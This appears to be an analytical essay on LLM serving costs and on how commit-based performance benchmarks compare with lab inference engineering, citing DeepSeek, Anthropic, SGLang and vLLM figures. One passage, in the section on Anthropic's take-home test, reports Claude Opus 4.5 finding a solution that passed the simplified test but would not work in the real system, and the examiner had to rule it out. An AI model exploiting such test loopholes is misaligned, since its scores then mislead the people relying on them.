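*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of DeepSeek's own account, covers 24 hours at the end of February 2025. V3 and R1 together occupied an average of 226.75 nodes, with a peak of 278. Each node is a machine with eight H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the nodes cost $87,072 for the day. DeepSeek moves some of them to research and training at night, when users send fewer requests.

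Another repost, Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, includes the rates per node.

| Measure | DeepSeek's figure for the 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion, of which 342 billion were already in a KV cache on disk |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Average output speed | 20 to 22 tokens per second |
| Prefill, per node | 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones |
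| Decode, per node | 14,800 output tokens per second |

These figures give a rough split of the nodes between decode and prefill. The output of 1.94 million tokens per second takes 131 nodes at the decode rate, and the input takes another 95 at the prefill rate. The total of 227 matches the reported average, so decode used about 58% of the nodes and prefill 42%.

The disk cache probably saved more than any kernel change could. If cached tokens took no time to process, the 95 prefill nodes processed only the other 266 billion tokens. Processing all 608 billion without the cache would have taken 218 prefill nodes and made the whole fleet 54% larger. The true saving is somewhat smaller, because reading from disk also takes time.

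According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, DeepSeek's account also explains how to enlarge batches with expert parallelism, hide transmission delays and balance the load. Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over many GPUs, which have to send tokens to one another. SGLang's developers have worked on the same problem. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes a deployment of DeepSeek-R1 that places experts that are often active together on the same node, which cut traffic between nodes and improved performance by about 5%. A 5% faster decode would have freed about six of DeepSeek's nodes, worth roughly $880,000 a year at $2 per GPU-hour.

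### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a more varied system. The company serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and splits each model across tens of chips or more. Each type of chip needs its own optimizations, but users are supposed to get equally good answers from all of them.

In early August 2025, a routing error began sending some short requests to servers set up for very long prompts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

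Another bug came from a misconfiguration on the TPU servers. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few users who asked a question in English got Thai characters in the answer.

The last bug was the hardest to diagnose. To pick the next token, the server finds the most probable candidates, and on TPUs Anthropic used a fast, approximate method. The approximation should have affected only unlikely tokens, but a fault in Google's compiler sometimes made it return completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault had been hidden by a workaround from December 2024, which engineers removed in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging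 tools were on.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations on a change and releases it to a small "canary" group of users before a wider release. These checks missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

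Two of the three bugs involved code written to make serving faster. The final repair also took performance engineering, because someone had to confirm by measurement that the exact method was no longer prohibitively slow. A benchmark made from performance commits would exclude that repair because it made the server slower.

### The two kinds of work compared

| | Tasks made from public commits | Work described by the labs |
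|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | ISO-Bench's prompt describes it | Engineers find it, sometimes starting from vague complaints |
| Size of change | Fewer than ten files in ISO-Bench, a median of 553 lines in SWE-Serve | From one setting to a new cache or router |
| Machines | One H100, or only a CPU in 12 SWE-Serve tasks | Hundreds of eight-GPU nodes, or models split over tens of chips |
| Traffic | A fixed benchmark command | Real requests that vary in length and by time of day |
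| Models and chips | Open models on Nvidia GPUs | The lab's own models, at Anthropic on three types of chip |
| Goal | TTFT or throughput compared with a reference patch | Low cost per token at acceptable speed and unchanged quality |
| Result of a mistake | A failed task | Bad answers to users until engineers undo the change |

The difference in traffic can determine whether a benchmark detects an optimization. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang* describes improvements that the engine's maintainers made for AgentX, a project that tests servers with the long, many-step sessions of AI agents. Context lengths in these sessions vary continuously, as they do in production, so a server that compiles a separate kernel for each length must compile one for nearly every request. The maintainers made the length a runtime input so one compiled kernel could handle every length. At a concurrency of 384, output throughput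 rose by 26.75% and mean TTFT fell by 36.25%. In a benchmark with one fixed prompt length, the server would have compiled its kernel during warm-up, and the change would probably have shown almost no gain.

Cost per token also depends on more than the speed of one server. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that SGLang, running on 12 nodes of eight H100s, produced 22,300 output tokens per second per node at a cost of $0.20 per million. At $2 per GPU-hour, a node costs $16 an hour and produces 80 million tokens, which also works out to $0.20 per million. The figure therefore seems to leave out the nodes that handle prefill. Dividing DeepSeek's whole daily bill by its output gives $0.52 per million. A patch that speeds up decode lowers only part of that cost, and idle machines raise it even if the code doesn't change.

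### Shared code and shared skills

The best evidence that the tasks resemble internal work is that some labs' engines share code with the public ones. In *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine*, DeepSeek says it built its internal engine on an early copy of vLLM, so an agent that knows vLLM's code should recognize the general structure. But DeepSeek has customized the engine heavily for its own models and tied it to its internal cluster tools, which it gave as reasons for contributing separate components to open projects instead of releasing the whole engine. A patch written for today's vLLM might therefore need a lot of work to fit DeepSeek's version.

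The public engines also perform well enough for commercial use. About two months after DeepSeek published its figures, LMSYS described SGLang's result on the 12 nodes as the first open-source implementation to nearly match them at large scale. The comparison is rough because SGLang's test used inputs of 2,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek's servers held an average of 4,989 tokens in the KV cache for each token they produced. In 2026, vLLM's developers reported that a vLLM deployment on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips ranked first among 12 providers of the Qwen 3.5 397B model. They said the optimizations were already in the public code or being added to it. This is good evidence that a company doesn't need a private engine to serve an open model fast. Outsiders can't compare vLLM with the engines that OpenAI or Anthropic use for their own models, because nobody outside those companies can run the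 models.

Some of the people who write the public code work for hardware makers and large AI companies. SemiAnalysis names SGLang maintainers from Meta, Nvidia and AMD. Some of their recent changes resemble ISO-Bench's tasks. For example, they removed a wait in each decode step while the CPU fetched a sequence length from the GPU. vLLM's commit fc542144 removed a similar wait. Small fixes like these still matter in engines that carry production traffic.

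Profiling, kernel-writing and scheduling skills also carry over, at least in part. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li et al., 2026), a team of agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three GPU kernels for DeepSeek's models. People set the rules and redirected the search but wrote no kernel code. In a contest's official evaluation, the agents' mixture-of-experts kernel ran 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, an open kernel library. That kernel would be useful to anyone who serves such a model on the same chips.

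In *FlashInfer-Bench*, Xing, Zhai and colleagues point out that real traffic differs from the uniform inputs of many kernel tests, and that putting a generated kernel into an engine takes extra engineering. Their software addresses the second problem by substituting the fastest validated kernel while SGLang or vLLM runs, without changing the engine's code. This makes a kernel easier to move from a benchmark into production than a scheduler or cache change, which affects the surrounding code.

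### Small, single-GPU and already solved

Most ISO-Bench tasks are small, local edits, but small changes can still be valuable. The expert-placement change at LMSYS improved performance by only about 5%, which is worth a lot across a fleet. A more serious objection to comparing the tasks with lab work is that they leave out the changes that save the most. DeepSeek's disk cache and its reuse of machines at night are decisions about the whole system, so they don't fit a benchmark that starts from one slow operation in one server.

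The restriction to one GPU is easier to address because it comes from the benchmarks' budgets, not from the public code. vLLM's developers list separate prefill and decode servers, load balancing between experts and overlapping of two batches among the optimizations behind 2,200 tokens per second per H200 on several machines. A benchmark builder with enough hardware could make tasks from these, and the tasks would also test for faults that a single GPU can't produce. SemiAnalysis describes one such fault in SGLang. When the prefill and decode servers divided the KV cache differently and part of a prompt was already cached, the transferred data could end up in the wrong places. In a test with a shared prompt of 127,500 tokens, the server retrieved 2 of 128 planted facts before the fix and all 128 afterwards, though it would have done well on a throughput test in both cases.

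Besides the risk of memorization, tasks made from performance commits differ from lab work because engineers have already written a faster version. An engineer at a lab has no guarantee that one exists and may spend a week on code that can't get much faster, so part of the job is knowing when to continue and when to stop. Luo and colleagues found their agents weak at this. The agents kept making small adjustments after progress had stalled, and sometimes discarded a good change because an unrelated bug had caused a failure. People had to push them in new directions.

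An agent is free to go beyond the engineers' patch, where nothing guarantees success, but none of the scoring rules gives it a reason to stop early when no gain is available. A benchmark could test this by including code that looks slow but that engineers had investigated and found to be near its performance limit, and counting the hours an agent spent on it.

Newer models may be better at open-ended investigation than these benchmarks can show. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from 2026, describes an upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little other information, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one debugging flag. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic also credits Claude with more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of API errors a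 thousand times rarer. Anthropic chose these examples itself, and neither is about cost per token. But they show agents finding problems in a lab's private systems, the part of the work that ISO-Bench's prompts leave out.

### Speed tests that Anthropic made itself

Anthropic also grades its models on speedup. It gives each new Claude release code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4.

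Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading the figure of 52 as a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A production server leaves much less. If a server already reaches 20 to 50% of its theoretical peak throughput, as one earlier account estimated, better code can speed it up by a factor of at most two to five on the same chips. A larger speedup would require reducing the amount of work, for example by using a smaller number format. The comparison with the human researcher is more informative, since the model and the researcher start from the same code. The test still differs from serving work because it involves training, has a single goal fixed in advance, and has no users whose waiting time might have to be balanced against throughput.

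The other test began as a take-home test for job candidates. Anthropic's performance team has used it since early 2024, and more than 1,000 candidates have completed it, according to Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Candidates get a program that walks through a tree of data on a simulated chip, and they rewrite it to finish in fewer clock cycles. The chip resembles a TPU. It can carry out several instructions at once and apply one instruction to many numbers, but the programmer has to manage its fast memory by hand. Hume, who leads performance optimization at Anthropic, avoided a deep-learning problem because most good candidates had never worked on one.

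Claude Opus 4 beat almost all human applicants on the original four-hour version. Hume responded with a harder two-hour version, on which Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result. The starting program took 18,532 cycles, according to Anthropic's notes on the published test, so dividing that number by Hume's cycle counts gives the speedups.

| Attempt | Cycles | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours with extra computation | 2,164 | 8.6 |
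| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session (about equal to the best human in two hours) | 1,790 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours with extra computation | 1,579 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with extra computation | 1,487 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours with an improved setup | 1,363 | 13.6 |

The published test starts from a slower program that takes about 147,700 cycles. Measured from that program, the same code that produced the last result has a speedup of 108 instead of 13.6. When Hume wrote, people with unlimited time had still done substantially better than Claude. The results stop at Claude Opus 4.5, and later models may have closed that gap.

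Counting simulated cycles removes the noise that makes real servers hard to measure. It also removes most of the context of a serving optimization, including other users, other machines, a large codebase and the risk of a bad release. Hume's attempt at a replacement test shows how much this context can matter. He simplified a real problem from his work, rearranging data on a TPU without delays in memory access. Claude Opus 4.5 found a clever solution that rearranged the whole computation instead. The solution was valid in the test but would not have worked in the real system, so Hume had to change the problem to rule it out.

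Claude also benefited from being told what was possible. On the two-hour test, it concluded, as most people do, that it had reached a limit on memory bandwidth, and it stopped. When Hume told it how few cycles were achievable, it found, after some thought, the trick that avoided the limit. Nobody can give a model that number for an unsolved problem in a lab.

For people, the test seemed to predict performance at work. The highest scorer among the early candidates began optimizing kernels immediately and worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. But a person who does well probably has broad engineering skills, while a model may have seen many similar puzzles. The job has also changed, and Anthropic's performance engineers now spend their time on hard debugging, systems design, performance analysis, checking correctness and simplifying Claude's code. Hume says these are hard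 to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. His current test uses unusual puzzles that look less like the job, because models had become too good at the realistic version.

### From a score to a serving bill

An agent that scores well on commit-based tasks can probably implement a described, local optimization in a lab's engine, provided that the engine resembles vLLM or SGLang. That would save engineers' time. The effect on the serving bill is much harder to predict, because it depends on where the patch applies. For a fixed amount of traffic,

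saving = (share of the bill affected) × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup).

A patch that made decode 10% faster on all of DeepSeek's servers would have saved 0.58 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.10), or 5.3% of the bill, where 0.58 is decode's share of the bill. If the patch worked for only one model that handled a quarter of the traffic, the saving would be about 1.3%. It would be smaller if the GPUs spent much of each step waiting for data from other nodes. The lab also benefits only if it uses the freed machines for something else, as DeepSeek does at night.

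A benchmark score doesn't include any of these shares. An agent could match the engineers on every ISO-Bench task and hardly change a lab's costs if the lab had already made the same optimizations. An agent with a mediocre score could produce a large saving if one of its few good ideas improved the cache. Engineers also have to check every patch before release, and Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck there.

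A lab could use its own commits to test how closely these tasks resemble its work. It would record how much each performance change released over, say, a year reduced cost per token, then calculate what share of the total saving came from changes that would qualify as tasks in a benchmark like ISO-Bench. If small changes measurable on one chip accounted for 30% of the saving (an invented figure), an agent that reproduced all of them would still miss the other 70%.

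The lab could also turn some of these internal commits into tasks and run the same agents on both the internal and public sets. The commits must not be in the models' training data, which a lab that trains on its own code should check. If the agents that do well on vLLM tasks also do well on the internal ones, the public score is a useful guide to performance on internal work. A correlation would be weak evidence with few agents. With eight agents and a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. Comparing each agent's success rates on the two sets would be more useful, especially if the lab matched the tasks for size and type.

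Both of these tests use problems that engineers had already solved. A better test would give agents the production profiles with no description of a bottleneck, and let them propose changes for a few months. The lab would deploy the patches that passed review to a random half of its servers. A large fleet makes small gains measurable. With 100 nodes in each half and 3% noise per node, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.8%, as long as the nodes vary independently. The lab could then compare the saving per month with what its engineers achieved over the same period, after subtracting the cost of the agents, the reviews and any changes it had to undo.
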